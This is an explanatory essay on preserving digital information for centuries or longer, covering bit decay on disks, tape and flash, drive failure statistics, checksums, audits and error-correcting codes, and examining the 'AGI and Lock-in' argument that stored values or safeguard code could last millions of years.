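# Preserving digital information intact across centuries and millennia

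## What has to survive for digital information to be intact?

Digital preservation keeps digital information usable beyond the life of the machines that made it. Libraries, archives, laboratories and space agencies do this work. The field's central standard, a reference model for an Open Archival Information System (OAIS), came from a committee of space agencies. Its current edition is ISO's *Space Data System Practices* (2025). The standard defines "long term" as any period long enough for changes in technology, or in the people who will use the information, to become a concern, with no upper limit.

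A record can become useful long after it was made. In *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage*, Baker, Shah and colleagues note that Chinese astronomers scratched eclipse observations onto bones and tortoise shells in the 12th century BC. About 3,200 years later, researchers used those observations to calculate that the Earth's accumulated clock error was a little over seven hours, and then used that figure to estimate the viscosity of its mantle. The oldest computer files, by comparison, are less than a century old.

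Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that future institutions could store a detailed value specification, a statement or model of the goals they are to follow, without error for millions of years or more. If that is right, it should also hold for safeguard code, meaning software that must keep working correctly to prevent a catastrophe. Whether experience with real storage supports the argument depends partly on what "without error" has to cover, which is more than keeping the bits unchanged.

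### Bits, files and perfect copies

A bit is a mark with two possible states, written as 0 and 1. On a hard disk the states are directions of magnetisation; in the simplest flash memory they are larger and smaller amounts of trapped electric charge. Eight bits make a byte, which can take 256 values, and a file is a sequence of bytes that a computer stores under a name. A byte's meaning depends on the code used to interpret it. In the usual code for English text, 01100011, the number 99, stands for the letter c, but in a photograph the same byte might be part of a shade of blue.

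An analogue recording holds its information in a quantity that varies continuously, such as the density of a dye. Such recordings decay, and New York Public Library's *Fixity and Data Loss in Libraries* mentions oxides flaking from VHS tape and dyes fading on photographs. A copying machine cannot separate the damage from the picture, so it reproduces both and adds some noise of its own. Digital marks weaken too, but a machine reading them only has to determine which of two states each mark is nearer to, and then it writes a fresh mark at full strength.

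Suppose, for illustration, that a signal runs from 0 to 1 and each copy adds a random error that follows the bell curve, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Errors in successive analogue copies build up with the square root of the number of copies, so after 100 generations the typical error is 0.05 × √100 = 0.5, half the full range and enough to destroy the signal. A digital copier that reads everything above 0.5 as a 1 and everything else as a 0 makes a mistake only when a single error exceeds 0.5, or ten standard deviations, which has a chance of about one in 10²³. Even after 100 successive copies of a trillion-bit file, the chance of a single wrong bit is below one in a billion. Real equipment does considerably worse, mostly because failed parts, faulty software and careless people cause errors that do not follow a bell curve.

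### Checksums, audit and repair

The custodian (the person or organisation responsible for keeping the data) still has to find out whether a copy is perfect. The standard tool is a checksum, a short number computed from a file and recomputed later. For example, a file containing only the word "can" has three bytes, 99, 97 and 110, which add up to 306. If one bit in the first byte flips years later, 99 becomes 98 and the file reads "ban". The sum is now 305, so anyone who recorded the original 306 can tell that the file has changed.

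Plain addition makes a poor checksum because it can't detect swapped letters; "nab" also adds up to 305. Archives therefore use better formulas, often cryptographic hashes, which mix every bit of the file into the result and are designed to make it infeasible to construct a different file with the same value. The Library of Congress (2014) shows two image files of the same size with different hashes, so a check on size alone would not have distinguished them. Digital Preservation Coalition's *Fixity* advises that MD5, a quick and widely supported hash, is sufficient for detecting accidental damage, but that a stronger one should be used where somebody might alter a file on purpose. Archivists call the property being tested "fixity", which NDSA (2014), an American alliance of preservation organisations, equates with bit-level integrity.

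In an audit, which engineers also call scrubbing, the custodian recomputes the checksum of every copy and compares it with the recorded value. If the two differ, the custodian repairs the damage by replacing the bad copy with a good one. A checksum is far too short to rebuild a file from and does not show where in the file the change lies, so repair requires a second copy or some other stored redundancy. The repair must happen before the last good copy goes bad.

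As a rule of thumb, the Digital Preservation Coalition suggests checking tapes once a year and hard disks every six months. Waiting for users to notice damage is a bad plan because, as Baker and colleagues point out, people rarely open the average item in an archive, so silent corruption (a change that no part of the system reports as an error) can accumulate for years before anyone asks for the file.

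Checksums can show whether a file's bits have changed, but not whether its information has survived. When an archive converts a file to a newer format, it deliberately changes the bits, so the old checksum no longer matches and the custodian has to record a new one, even though the information may be intact. It is also possible for every checksum in an archive to match when no one can open any of the files.

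### Five things that have to last

For this reason ISO's OAIS standard requires more than matching bits; preserved information must also be understandable and usable. The Digital Curation Centre summarizes PREMIS, a widely used scheme for the records that archives keep about their files, as covering viability, renderability, understandability, authenticity and identity. The Digital Preservation Coalition gives almost the same list, with availability and persistence in place of viability. For a program, renderability involves two separate needs, because somebody has to be able to run it as well as read it. If we group identity (knowing which object is which) with authenticity, five things have to last: the bits, the means to decode them, the ability to run them if they are code, their meaning, and proof that they are authentic. Any of these can fail while the others survive. Most of the cases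 below come from Baker and colleagues.

**The bits** have to survive, or there is nothing to open or interpret. A customer of Ofoto, an early online photo service, lost all her digital pictures because she had not bought anything within the required interval. The company had sent its warnings to an old email address.

**The means to decode the bits must also survive.** A person can learn very little from the raw bits of a JPEG picture until software that follows the JPEG standard turns them into pixels, an example that Dal Libraries' *Representation information* takes from an earlier edition of OAIS. JPEG has a published standard, but camera makers also have their own "RAW" formats, which are often undocumented. When a company closes or drops its format, photographers can lose large amounts of work even if every bit survives. Encryption is the extreme case, because even a perfectly preserved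 file is unreadable without the key.

**Programs must still run.** An engineer may be able to read every instruction in an old program but still not get it to start. The program may need a processor that nobody makes any more, or an outside service such as a licence server, a vendor's computer that must approve the program before it will work. Decades later the vendor may not exist. This requirement matters more for safeguard code than for almost anything else in an archive, because that code has to run to protect anyone.

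**The meaning of the data has to survive.** A large IT company closed a research laboratory and asked for its projects to be saved to tape and sent to another laboratory. Few people knew about the tapes, and nobody documented what they held. When researchers later wanted some of the data, nobody knew what was on which tape, and there was too much data to rebuild an index. In a value specification, the meanings of the words can also change, and interpreting the stored goals after such a change is a hard problem.

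Proof that the information is authentic has to survive. Officials have "sanitised" US government websites to fit an administration's views. The altered pages open normally, make sense, and match any checksum computed after the alteration. To show that a record is the original, a custodian needs a trustworthy history of who held it and what they changed. *Understanding PREMIS*, a guide to the PREMIS metadata scheme, calls this digital provenance and warns that preservation work can put authenticity in doubt because it sometimes changes the original.

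That last warning reflects a conflict between the requirements. Converting an old file keeps it decodable but changes its bits and gives the custodian a longer history to prove. If the custodian leaves the file alone, its history stays simple to prove, but the software that can open it disappears.

### How much, and for how long

The difficulty grows with the amount of information and the length of time. The sizes below are round figures for illustration. They assume six bytes for each word of text, 40 for each line of code and two for each of an AI model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves). The last column assumes that each bit has a one in 400 billion chance of changing each year and that nobody repairs anything. That rate is invented, chosen so that the charter would have one changed bit in a million years.

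| Item | Size | Bits | Expected changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written charter, 8,000 words | 50 kilobytes | 400,000 | 1 in a million years |
| Program, one million lines | 40 megabytes | 320 million | 1 in 1,250 years |
| Weights of an AI model, one trillion numbers | 2 terabytes | 16 trillion | 40 a year |
| National archive | 10 petabytes | 80,000 trillion | 200,000 a year |

The expected number of changes is bits × years × rate, so a medium that would preserve a charter for geological time would damage a large model within days or weeks. Some changes matter more than others. A reader can correct a misspelt word from context. In a model's weights, flipping the last bit of a number makes almost no difference, but flipping a bit in its exponent can turn a tiny number into an enormous one.

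Larger collections also take longer to audit. At one gigabyte a second, a single machine can read one copy of the model's weights in 33 minutes and one copy of the national archive in about 116 days. The University of Melbourne's *Fixity checking* advises custodians to weigh the cost and environmental impact of the computing before deciding how often to check.

Over time, data accumulates more errors and also has to move to new machines. Baker and colleagues put the typical life of computing hardware at five years, which means about 20 moves in a century and 200,000 in a million years. Practitioners tend to think about the shorter end of that range. In *14 Designs for Digital Preservation in 2025*, Neely-Cohen (2025) asked scholars, archivists and engineers what storage system they would build with unlimited funding and a target of "at least a century".

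### The claim that stored values could last for millions of years

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They argue that writing preserves too little of what people value. For example, nobody can now establish what the Bible's writers would have thought about technologies they never saw. With AGI, an institution could instead store whole minds, either emulated human brains or AI systems that had studied its aims in detail, and consult them when a new case came up. Error-correcting codes, which add extra bits that let a computer restore a limited number of wrong ones, can make small hardware errors as rare as anyone likes for a modest amount of extra storage, even over a billion years, according to a calculation they refer to. These codes can't save data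 inside a computer that a meteor hits, but such events, they say, are typically rare and tend to be noticeable. The institution would guard against them by keeping copies in many distant places, on Earth and eventually in space, and replacing each one as it failed. Only a worldwide catastrophe or intelligent action could then destroy the information.

They describe this part of their case as "solid" but are less sure that AI systems would keep the same goals while continuing to learn. Their whole argument is about what AGI would make feasible, and they say little about how likely anyone is to do it.

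The answer matters because methods that preserve digital information would preserve good and bad values equally well. An institution with badly chosen, inflexible values could be an existential catastrophe, a permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, if nothing ever weakened it. Formation Research, a group concerned with such lock-in, fully accepts the storage argument and worries about this outcome. But people who want human rights or liberal democracy to survive for a very long time may need some of the same stability, if only to stop worse values from becoming permanent. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman find it plausible that a good institution would resist all change except from a few sources it endorses, such as voting or moral reflection. Such an institution would still need an uncorrupted record of what counts as a vote.

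## How do stored bits decay on disks, tape and flash memory?

The table above uses an invented decay rate. Real media lose bits in several ways, some slow and some sudden, and the hardware that reads and writes a medium often fails long before the medium does.

### Magnetic grains, trapped charge and dye

A hard disk stores bits in a thin film of metal grains, each a few nanometres across, on a spinning platter. A head flying just above the surface magnetises a small patch of grains in one direction or the other, and later senses that direction. Heat constantly disturbs the grains and occasionally reverses the magnetisation of one. If E is the energy needed to reverse a grain and kT is the thermal energy at the disk's temperature, the average wait for a reversal is very roughly e^(E/kT) billionths of a second. That is about 3.6 billion years when E/kT is 60, but seven and a half years when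 it is 40. E grows with the volume of the grain, so shrinking a grain's volume by a third lowers the ratio from 60 to 40. To fit more bits on a platter, engineers need smaller grains, so they have to switch to alloys that are harder to magnetise.

Real platters do worse than the ideal because grains vary in size and neighbouring bits affect each other magnetically. David Rosenthal, an engineer from Stanford's LOCKSS programme ("Lots of Copies Keep Stuff Safe"), says in his talk *Archival Storage* (DSHR's Blog, 2025) that data on a platter lasts about 25 years. The motor, bearings, heads and electronics rarely last that long. When one of them fails, the bits are usually still on the platter, but the owner needs a recovery laboratory to read them.

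Tape also stores bits magnetically, in particles held by a polymer binder on a long plastic film. Damp and heat break down the binder, the film stretches or shrinks so that the tracks no longer line up with the head, and every pass through a drive wears the surface. Manufacturers rate cartridges for up to 30 years in cool, dry storage. A cartridge has no motor or read heads, so it avoids many of the causes of disk failure, but reading it still requires a working drive of the right generation.

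A flash memory cell stores data as the number of electrons trapped on a tiny piece of material surrounded by insulator. The electrons slowly leak away. Heat speeds the leak, and so does use, because each erasure pulls electrons through the insulator and damages it. Storing more bits per cell also makes errors more likely. A cell that stores one bit needs only two distinguishable levels of charge, while a cell that stores four bits needs 16, so a much smaller leak can change the stored value. A drive can find fading cells and rewrite them only while it has power. The industry's endurance standard requires a consumer drive that has used up its rated writes to hold data for only one year unpowered at 30 °C. In *Keeping Bits Safe*, Rosenthal quotes engineers who warn that an error rate for flash means little unless it comes with limits on both the number of rewrites and the time since the last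 one.

A factory-pressed optical disc stores bits as pits moulded into plastic under a reflective metal layer. A recordable disc stores them as spots that the burner's laser darkens in a layer of dye. Light and heat fade the dye, air that gets past the lacquer corrodes the metal, and scratches cause further damage.

### How often whole drives fail

The best public figures on disks come from Backblaze, a cloud storage company that has published failure counts for its own drives since 2013. *Q2 2026 Drive Stats* (Doyle, 2026) reports 1,498 failures among 354,415 drives between April and June 2026. Those drives ran for a combined 31.55 million days, or about 86,400 years, so the annualised failure rate was 1.73 percent (1,498 ÷ 86,400). The rate was 1.55 percent in 2024 and 1.36 percent in 2025, according to Backblaze's report for 2025.

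An average like this covers very different drives, as a few models from Doyle's table show.

| Model | Average age | Drives | Failures in the quarter | Annualised rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Digital 22 TB (WUH722222ALE6L4) | 1.6 years | 45,665 | 63 | 0.55% |
| Seagate 24 TB (ST24000NM002H) | 1.0 years | 9,631 | 78 | 3.30% |
| Toshiba 14 TB (MG07ACA14TA) | 5.6 years | 37,171 | 179 | 1.94% |
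| HGST 12 TB (HUH721212ALN604) | 7.0 years | 9,694 | 180 | 7.63% |
| Seagate 10 TB (ST10000NM0086) | 8.5 years | 965 | 22 | 9.33% |
| Seagate 8 TB (ST8000DM002) | 9.6 years | 6,903 | 38 | 2.46% |

Age only partly explains the failure rates in this table. The one-year-old Seagate model is failing faster than the one that is nearly ten years old. But old drives account for much of the recent rise in failures. The fleet had 1,030 failures in the first quarter of 2026, a rate of 1.24 percent, according to Backblaze (2026). The second quarter had 468 more failures than the first, and just over half of that increase came from three models with average ages between five and a half and nearly nine years: the Toshiba and HGST drives in the table and another 8 TB Seagate.

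Tom's Hardware's *Peer-reviewed study of 443,000 Backblaze hard drives ranks HGST most reliable* describes an analysis of 12 years of Backblaze data by two economists, Christoph Siemroth and Yeomyung Park. They found that the monthly failure rate of Toshiba drives more than quadruples after 60 months in service, while the rate for Seagate drives starts high and stays level. Each extra degree Celsius raised failure rates by 2.1 percent, which compounds to about 23 percent over ten degrees.

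Nearly 147,000 of the drives in that study left the fleet without failing, mostly because Backblaze wanted bigger ones, and only 0.52 percent ran for more than ten years. So the largest public record of disk failures contains almost nothing about how disks behave at 15 years, let alone 30. The failure rates also reflect the care Backblaze took of its drives. When one model developed two separate mechanical faults, the company switched those drives off and on less often and held some in reserve, which kept the failure rate down. It also counts a drive as failed when it is present one day and missing the next, so it misses drives that fail on their first day.

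Makers of data-centre drives commonly state a mean time to failure of 2.5 million hours, or 285 years. They can get this number by running 1,000 new drives for 2,500 hours, seeing one failure, and dividing the total hours by the number of failures. The result describes the risk of failure while drives are new, but it can't predict how long a drive will last because it leaves out ageing. By the same arithmetic, if one in 1,000 people aged 25 dies in a year, 25-year-olds have a mean time to failure of 1,000 years.

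Makers who quote 2.5 million hours are claiming that about 0.35 percent of drives in their prime will fail each year. Backblaze's latest failure rate is about five times that, although its fleet includes many drives well past their prime. *Bit Preservation* (Rosenthal, 2010) cites field studies from 2007 in which operators replaced disks two to four times as often as the makers' specifications implied. Some of those disks were probably healthy, since a later analysis found that operators often blamed the disk for faults elsewhere in the system.

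### Unreadable sectors

The failure of a whole drive is obvious, but smaller losses also happen inside drives that otherwise work. A disk divides its surface into sectors, typically of 512 or 4,096 bytes, and stores an error-correcting code with each one. If a sector has more wrong bits than the code can correct, the drive reports that it can't read the sector.

Manufacturers specify a maximum rate of unrecoverable read errors. Rosenthal notes on DSHR's Blog that a typical limit for a disk is one error for every 10¹⁵ bits read. At that rate, reading a petabyte (8 × 10¹⁵ bits) could produce up to eight errors on drives that meet their specification, though the usual number is far lower. The limit for LTO-9 tape is one error in 10²⁰ bits, or one for every 12,500 petabytes, but the error rate rises steeply as a tape wears.

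These limits apply to each bit read, however long it has been stored. *Keeping Bits Safe* points out that they don't include a time period, so a custodian cannot use them to calculate how much data will still be readable in 50 years.

### Silent corruption in two large storage systems

When a drive can't read a sector, it reports an error, and the custodian can fetch another copy. Silent corruption alters data without triggering an error. Engineers had shared anecdotes about it for years before two groups measured it at scale, on equipment that is now nearly two decades old.

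*An Analysis of Data Corruption in the Storage Stack* (Bairavasundaram, Goodson and colleagues, 2008) used records covering 1.53 million disk drives over 41 months, from storage systems that NetApp had sold to hundreds of customers. The systems stored a checksum with each block of data, so they could detect corruption that the drives had not reported. The researchers counted three kinds of corruption. In a checksum mismatch, a block's contents do not match its checksum. In an identity discrepancy, the block is internally consistent but belongs somewhere else, which can happen when a drive writes data to the wrong place or reports a write that it never made. In a parity inconsistency, the data on several disks disagrees with the redundant information stored alongside it.

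They found more than 400,000 silent corruptions, about one for every four drives, though the incidents clustered in space and time. More than 30,000 of them were discovered only when the system was rebuilding a failed disk, which is when corruption is harder to repair. Suppose two disks hold the bits 1 and 0, and a third holds a parity bit, set to 1 because the number of 1s is odd. If the first disk fails, the array can calculate from the other two that its bit was 1. But if the 0 on the second disk has silently turned into a 1, the same calculation gives 0, and both bits are now wrong. A checksum prevents this error by detecting the corrupted bit, but the disk failure has already used up some or all of the redundancy needed to repair it.

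*Silent Corruptions* (Kelemen, 2007) describes a small program that CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, used to test its storage. The program wrote a known pattern into a two-gigabyte file, read it back and raised an alert if anything differed. It ran in the background on about 3,500 machines. By April 2007 it had reported about 1,000 incidents in 41 petabytes of traffic, on some 170 machines, and was reporting two to five new ones a day.

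Very little of the damage appeared to come from ageing magnetic grains. Single and double flipped bits were associated with faulty memory chips, which are discussed in a separate section below. The program also found 64-kilobyte blocks of old data where new data should have been, mostly on machines where a disk command had timed out. Small chunks of random-looking data tended to appear when a machine was running short of memory, and some files contained unexplained runs of zeros. Kelemen concluded that eliminating such errors seemed impossible and that the first step was to detect them.

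*Keeping Bits Safe* reports that six months of testing at CERN found silent corruption in about 192 million bytes. Rereading did not recover the correct data for about two-thirds of them. These permanently damaged bytes made up about 1.2 billionths of all the data written, which implies that CERN had written roughly 100 petabytes.

The program Kelemen describes wrote and reread each pattern in a little over an hour, so it was mostly catching mistakes made in handling data, not decay over half a year. Those mistakes recur with every copy. At CERN's rate, a fresh copy of the two-terabyte AI model in the earlier table would contain about 2,400 bad bytes on average, and a fresh copy of the 50-kilobyte charter would contain 0.00006. The second average is slightly misleading, because one misplaced 64-kilobyte block could replace the entire charter. In practice, the copy of the charter would nearly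 always be perfect, but very occasionally it would contain entirely different data. Comparing checksums after each copy would catch both scattered bad bytes and a replaced charter, provided that the original is still there.

Other parts of the system also lose data, or at least access to it. StorageMojo's *It's the disks, right?* (2008) summarises a study of the causes of storage failures across 1.8 million disks in 39,000 NetApp systems. Rosenthal reports that every other component contributed to the failures as well as the disks, so a medium that never decayed would not prevent them all.

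### Discs that outlasted expectations

Cheap media sometimes last much longer than anyone would have guaranteed. Rosenthal backs up his mail and web server to recordable discs every week, and once a year he rereads a sample of the old ones. In 2025 he published results for 45 discs written between January 2004 and May 2013. They are low-cost brands, stored without special care and read in consumer drives. All 45 were good, including CD-Rs more than 20 years old and DVD-Rs nearly 18 years old.

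This is one man's collection of only 45 discs, kept in one climate. If 6 percent of such discs had gone bad, he would still have had about a one in 16 chance of seeing no failures. But the result is evidence against the idea that home-burned discs inevitably fail within a few years. He concludes that consumers have an affordable way to archive their data but do not want it, since the market for discs and drives is dying.

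Rosenthal chose DVD-Rs because nobody can alter them once they are written, not for their long life. A backup exists so that its owner can recover from a fire or an attack, and its useful life runs only from the last backup before the disaster to the recovery. For Rosenthal that is a week at worst, and he almost never needs a disc that is more than a few weeks old. An organisation can therefore run excellent backups for decades without learning whether its data would survive 20 years on a shelf. Archival data, which he defines as data no longer valuable enough to justify keeping on readily accessible storage, has to survive that long.

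Longer-lived hardware is possible, but few people will pay for it. According to Rosenthal, Seagate built disk drives with a 25-year life and found that customers would not accept the higher price, because they expected to replace their drives with denser ones after about five years. Tape libraries likewise move data to new cartridges long before the old ones wear out.

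## How long could copying and error correction keep data intact in theory?

A disk, tape or flash drive will not hold data for millennia unattended, but engineers build very reliable storage from these parts by storing redundant data and repairing damage faster than it accumulates. In theory, these two methods can preserve a petabyte for a billion years.

### Correcting a wrong bit

The simplest error-correcting code is repetition. If a computer stores each bit three times and reads back 1, 0, 1, it can use the majority value, 1, but this triples the storage needed. In 1950 Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs, published a code that needs less storage. It adds three check bits to every four bits of data and corrects any single wrong bit among the seven.

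Number the positions from 1 to 7. The data goes in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7, and the check bits go in 1, 2 and 4. Each check bit makes the number of 1s in its own group even:

- Check 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7.
- Check 2 covers positions 2, 3, 6 and 7.
- Check 4 covers positions 4, 5, 6 and 7.

To store the data 1011, the computer puts 1, 0, 1 and 1 in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7. The first group has two 1s, so check 1 is 0. The second has three, so check 2 is 1. The third has two, so check 4 is 0. The stored word is 0110011.

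Suppose position 6 flips, leaving 0110001. The group for check 1 still has an even number of 1s, but the groups for checks 2 and 4 now have an odd number. Hamming chose the groups so that the numbers of the failed checks add up to the position of the error. Here 2 + 4 = 6, so the computer flips position 6 back.

The code cannot correct two wrong bits in the same block. If positions 6 and 7 both flip, only check 1 fails, so the computer flips position 1, which was correct. The block now has three wrong bits, but it passes every check and decodes as 1000. Such failures are rare if errors are independent. When each bit has a one in a million chance of being wrong, only about one block in 48 billion has two or more errors. The codes inside disks and tapes protect far longer blocks and correct many more wrong bits, but they can also miscorrect when the number of errors exceeds their limit.

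### Rebuilding missing blocks

When a whole drive fails, the system can identify which data is missing. Coding theorists call a loss at a known location an erasure, and repairing one takes less redundancy than repairing an error at an unknown location.

A straight line shows how an erasure code works. To protect two data values, 3 and 5, a computer can treat them as heights above points 1 and 2 on an axis. The line through them reaches 7 above point 3 and 9 above point 4. The computer stores all four heights on different drives. Any two points determine the line, so any two surviving drives are enough to recover both data values. With ten data blocks, the computer uses a curve that ten points determine and calculates four more points on it as parity blocks. Any ten of the 14 blocks are then enough to rebuild the rest. Real systems do this in a finite arithmetic that stops the numbers from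 growing.

Facebook used this arrangement, a Reed-Solomon code, for some of its rarely read files. *XORing Elephants* (Sathiamoorthy, Dimakis and colleagues, 2013) explains that the code survives the loss of any four blocks with 40 percent extra storage. Keeping three full copies takes 200 percent extra and guarantees surviving only two losses. If each block independently has a 1 percent chance of disappearing before anyone repairs it, a set of ten data blocks loses data about once in 100,000 cases with three copies, and about once in 5.4 million with the code.

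The drawback is slow repair, because the system must read ten blocks to recalculate a lost block from the code, instead of the one it would read from a copy. In a Facebook cluster of 3,000 machines, each holding about 15 terabytes, 20 or more machines failed on a typical day. Only 8 percent of the data used the code at the time, and Sathiamoorthy and colleagues estimated that raising this to half would saturate the network with repair traffic. They designed a variant that repairs a single lost block by reading five others. It adds two parity blocks, which take 14 percent more storage than the original code. In their simple reliability model, the variant lengthened the average time before data loss about a hundredfold, partly because repairs finished sooner.

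### Shannon's limit, and the effect of time

In 1948 Claude Shannon proved a limit on what error-correcting codes can achieve. His noisy-channel theorem applies to any channel, meaning anything that carries a message and sometimes corrupts it, including a disk that stores data to be read later. Every channel has a capacity, which for a disk is the largest fraction of the stored bits that can be data rather than redundancy. Below that fraction, codes exist that make the chance of an error as small as desired, provided the message is long enough.

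If each bit flips independently with probability p, the capacity is

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

When 1 percent of the bits are wrong, the capacity is 0.92 bits of data per stored bit, so about 9 percent extra storage can be enough. When 10 percent are wrong, the data needs nearly twice its size in total storage. At 50 percent the capacity is zero, because the bits read back are random and carry no information about the original data.

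*AGI and Lock-in* bases its claim about cheap, near-perfect storage on this theorem. It adds that the theorem doesn't show how to construct the codes, although the best modern codes approach the limit. It also notes that error correction methods assume discrete data and some independence between errors.

Shannon's result applies to a single trip through a channel, and for stored data p grows with the time between writing and reading. If bits flip at random at a constant rate, a bit half-life is the time after which a bit has a 50 percent chance of having flipped at least once. After one half-life, 37.5 percent of the bits are wrong (some have flipped and flipped back), and even with an ideal code the stored copy must be about 22 times the size of the data. After ten half-lives it must be about 1.5 trillion times the size. Coding alone therefore can't preserve data through many half-lives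 on an untouched medium. A person or machine has to read the data while errors are still few, correct them and write a clean copy, which resets p to zero.

### Two copies and the speed of repair

The value of prompt repair is easiest to see with two plain copies. Suppose each has a mean life of M years, and damage to either stays unrepaired for an average of T years, with T much shorter than M. Either copy may fail first, so first failures occur at a rate of 2/M a year. The data is lost if the other copy fails before the repair, which has a chance of about T/M. Multiplying the two gives 2T/M² losses a year, so

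mean time to data loss = M² / 2T.

The results below assume that each copy lasts 100 years on average. The formula doesn't apply when nobody makes repairs, so the last row comes from an exact calculation.

| Time before repair | Mean time to data loss | Chance of loss within 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 1.8 million years | 0.05% |
| One month | 60,000 years | 1.7% |
| Six months | 10,000 years | 9.5% |
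| Never repaired | 150 years | 99.99% |

A custodian who audits once a year finds silent damage an average of six months after it occurs, and fast repair cannot shorten that delay. With annual audits, the data lasts about 10,000 years on average before it is lost, compared with 1.8 million years if every fault on the same hardware were noticed and fixed within a day. Adding a second copy that nobody checks extends the average life of the data by only 50 years. Ten unchecked copies would last an average of just 293 years, because an extra copy helps only if it happens to outlive the others.

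A mean life of 100 years here means a 1 in 100 risk of failure each year. Like the makers' figures for new drives, it leaves out ageing, so the custodian has to replace hardware before it wears out. Backblaze's latest annual failure rate of 1.73 percent corresponds to a mean life of 58 years. If each failed drive is replaced and its data copied again within a day, a pair of such drives would keep its data for about 610,000 years on average. But an archive that filled 10,000 such pairs would lose the data on one pair about every 61 years.

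### Damage that nobody has noticed

Baker and colleagues presented a fuller model at the EuroSys conference in 2006. It separates visible faults, such as a dead disk, from latent ones, such as silent corruption, which nobody can repair until an audit or a reader finds them. When latent faults are the more common kind, the model's mean time to data loss is

α × L² / (D + R),

where L is the mean time to a latent fault, D is the average time to detect it and R is the time to repair it. The factor α is 1 when faults are independent and smaller when one fault makes another more likely.

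In a 2005 preprint, Baker and colleagues applied the model to a pair of mirrored disks. One disk's specification gave a mean time to a visible fault of 1.4 million hours (160 years). They assumed that latent faults were five times as frequent, so the mean time to a latent fault, L, was 32 years. Without audits, the calculated mean time to data loss was also 32 years, with a 79 percent chance of loss within 50 years. With three audits a year, the mean time rose to 6,129 years and the 50-year risk fell to 0.8 percent.

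These figures are rough. The formula counts first faults in only one of the two copies, so by the reasoning behind M²/2T the audited figure should be about 3,060 years. But the model also treats any two overlapping faults as fatal, although two disks with bad sectors in different places can each be repaired from the other. For the unaudited case, it also assumes that a first hidden fault always ends in loss. Correcting all this would change both figures, but audits would still make the expected life many times longer.

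The value of α matters at least as much. Setting it to 0.1 cut the 6,129 years to 613. Baker and colleagues thought α could vary over at least five orders of magnitude, depending on how many causes of failure the copies share. Their formula for larger numbers of copies multiplies by α again for every copy added, so a low value can cancel most of the benefit of the extra copies.

Audits use power and wear out drives. Auditing tapes also means fetching, mounting and returning them, and they can be mishandled at each step. Automatic repair software can write bad data over good, which turns a visible fault into a hidden one. Some of the extra work of auditing is avoidable, at least on disks. Schwarz, Xin and colleagues (2004), in *Disk Scrubbing in Large Archival Storage Systems*, found that a system could do very well by checking disks only when they were already switched on for another reason.

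Spending money on more copies often protects data better than spending it on better drives. At 2005 prices, an enterprise drive cost about 14 times as much per byte as a consumer drive, so a library could have bought many extra copies on consumer drives for the same money. According to its maker's specifications, the enterprise drive had a 3 percent risk of a visible fault over five years, compared with 7 percent for the consumer drive, and six expected unreadable bits, compared with eight.

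All these calculations are optimistic. *Keeping Bits Safe* points out that such models typically assume independent errors and bug-free software, and ignore operators' mistakes and attacks, so they can only estimate the minimum rate of loss. A mean time to data loss also doesn't show how much data is lost. A system that loses a kilobyte every thousand years may be much better than one that loses everything every million years.

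### A petabyte for a billion years

*AGI and Lock-in* supports its claim about billion-year storage by citing a calculation that Finnveden wrote in reply to a comment. The commenter had asked how much longer a petabyte would have to be for the chance of an error over a billion years to fall below 1 percent, and Finnveden answered that it would have to be 25 times longer.

He assumed that each bit has a chance of 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ of flipping on any given day. The system stores several copies of each bit, and once a day it takes a majority vote among them and resets any that disagree. With three copies, an error gets through only if two flip on the same day, and with five only if three do. A petabyte has 8 × 10¹⁵ bits and a billion years has 3.65 × 10¹¹ days, which gives these results:

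| Copies of each bit | Chance that a given bit goes wrong | Expected bits gone wrong in the petabyte |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% | Nearly all |
| 3 | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 million |
| 5 | 1.2 × 10⁻²⁰ | 0.0001 |

With five copies, the whole petabyte has a 99.99 percent chance of surviving without an error. To protect against earthquakes and accidental deletions, Finnveden then put five copies at each of five sites, for a total of 25 petabytes. He gave each site a 0.1 percent chance per day of losing its data and assumed that someone would notice the loss and replace the data within a day. The chance of all five sites losing their data on the same day is 10⁻¹⁵, so the data has a 99.96 percent chance of surviving a billion years.

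The arithmetic is right except for a small error: counting by calendar days misses cases in which the sites fail on either side of midnight and are all down at once. If we extend the reasoning for two copies to five, the risk is five times higher and the chance of survival is 99.8 percent, still well within the 1 percent target. Twenty-five copies are probably more than necessary, because efficient codes can give the same protection as fivefold repetition in much less space. Finnveden had in mind a few crucial files, such as the minds of some decision-makers, and thought that using this method to store everything a civilisation produces would be a serious burden. With 25 copies, a two-terabyte AI model would take up 50 terabytes.

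The error rate is poorly sourced. It comes from *Cosmic rays what is the probability they will affect a program* (Harrison, 2010), a question posted to an online forum for programmers. One reply quoted Wikipedia's summary of IBM studies from the 1990s, which suggested about one error a month in 256 megabytes of RAM, a computer's working memory. Finnveden converted this to a rate per bit per day. He noted that RAM is probably more volatile than storage, so the true rate could be much lower.

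The error rate could also be higher. Another reply to Harrison quoted Google's *DRAM Errors in the Wild* (2009), which reported average rates roughly 40 to 120 times the one Finnveden used. At those rates, five copies would leave roughly six to 170 wrong bits in the petabyte. Seven copies would reduce the expected number to about one in a million or less. So an error rate a hundred times higher would require only two more copies, provided that errors are independent. But some of Google's memory modules produced huge numbers of errors, and five copies of a bit on one bad module would be of little use.

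The most important assumption is that the copies fail independently. *AGI and Lock-in* treats this as reasonable for small hardware errors but not for larger events. If a single event destroyed all five sites only once every ten million years, there would be a hundred such events in a billion years, however well voting among the copies corrected errors in between.

The calculation also depends on detecting errors promptly. If the votes took place once a year instead of once a day, about 13 bits in the petabyte would go wrong over the billion years. Delay matters even more for the sites. If replacing a lost site took a month, the average time before all five were down together would fall from about 550 billion years to about 680,000 years.

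Finnveden also assumed that the voting itself almost never fails. He thought voting errors would be negligible compared with those from cosmic rays if designers kept the voting errors independent, though he acknowledged that this might require more than five copies. Whether machines can check their own calculations this reliably is a separate problem.

Finally, he explicitly assumed a working civilisation that supplies electricity and replaces failing hardware. For a drive that nobody touches for a billion years, he thought the main challenge would be finding a storage unit that doesn't age, because error correction can't help once a whole disk has lost its magnetism.

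### The cost of never stopping

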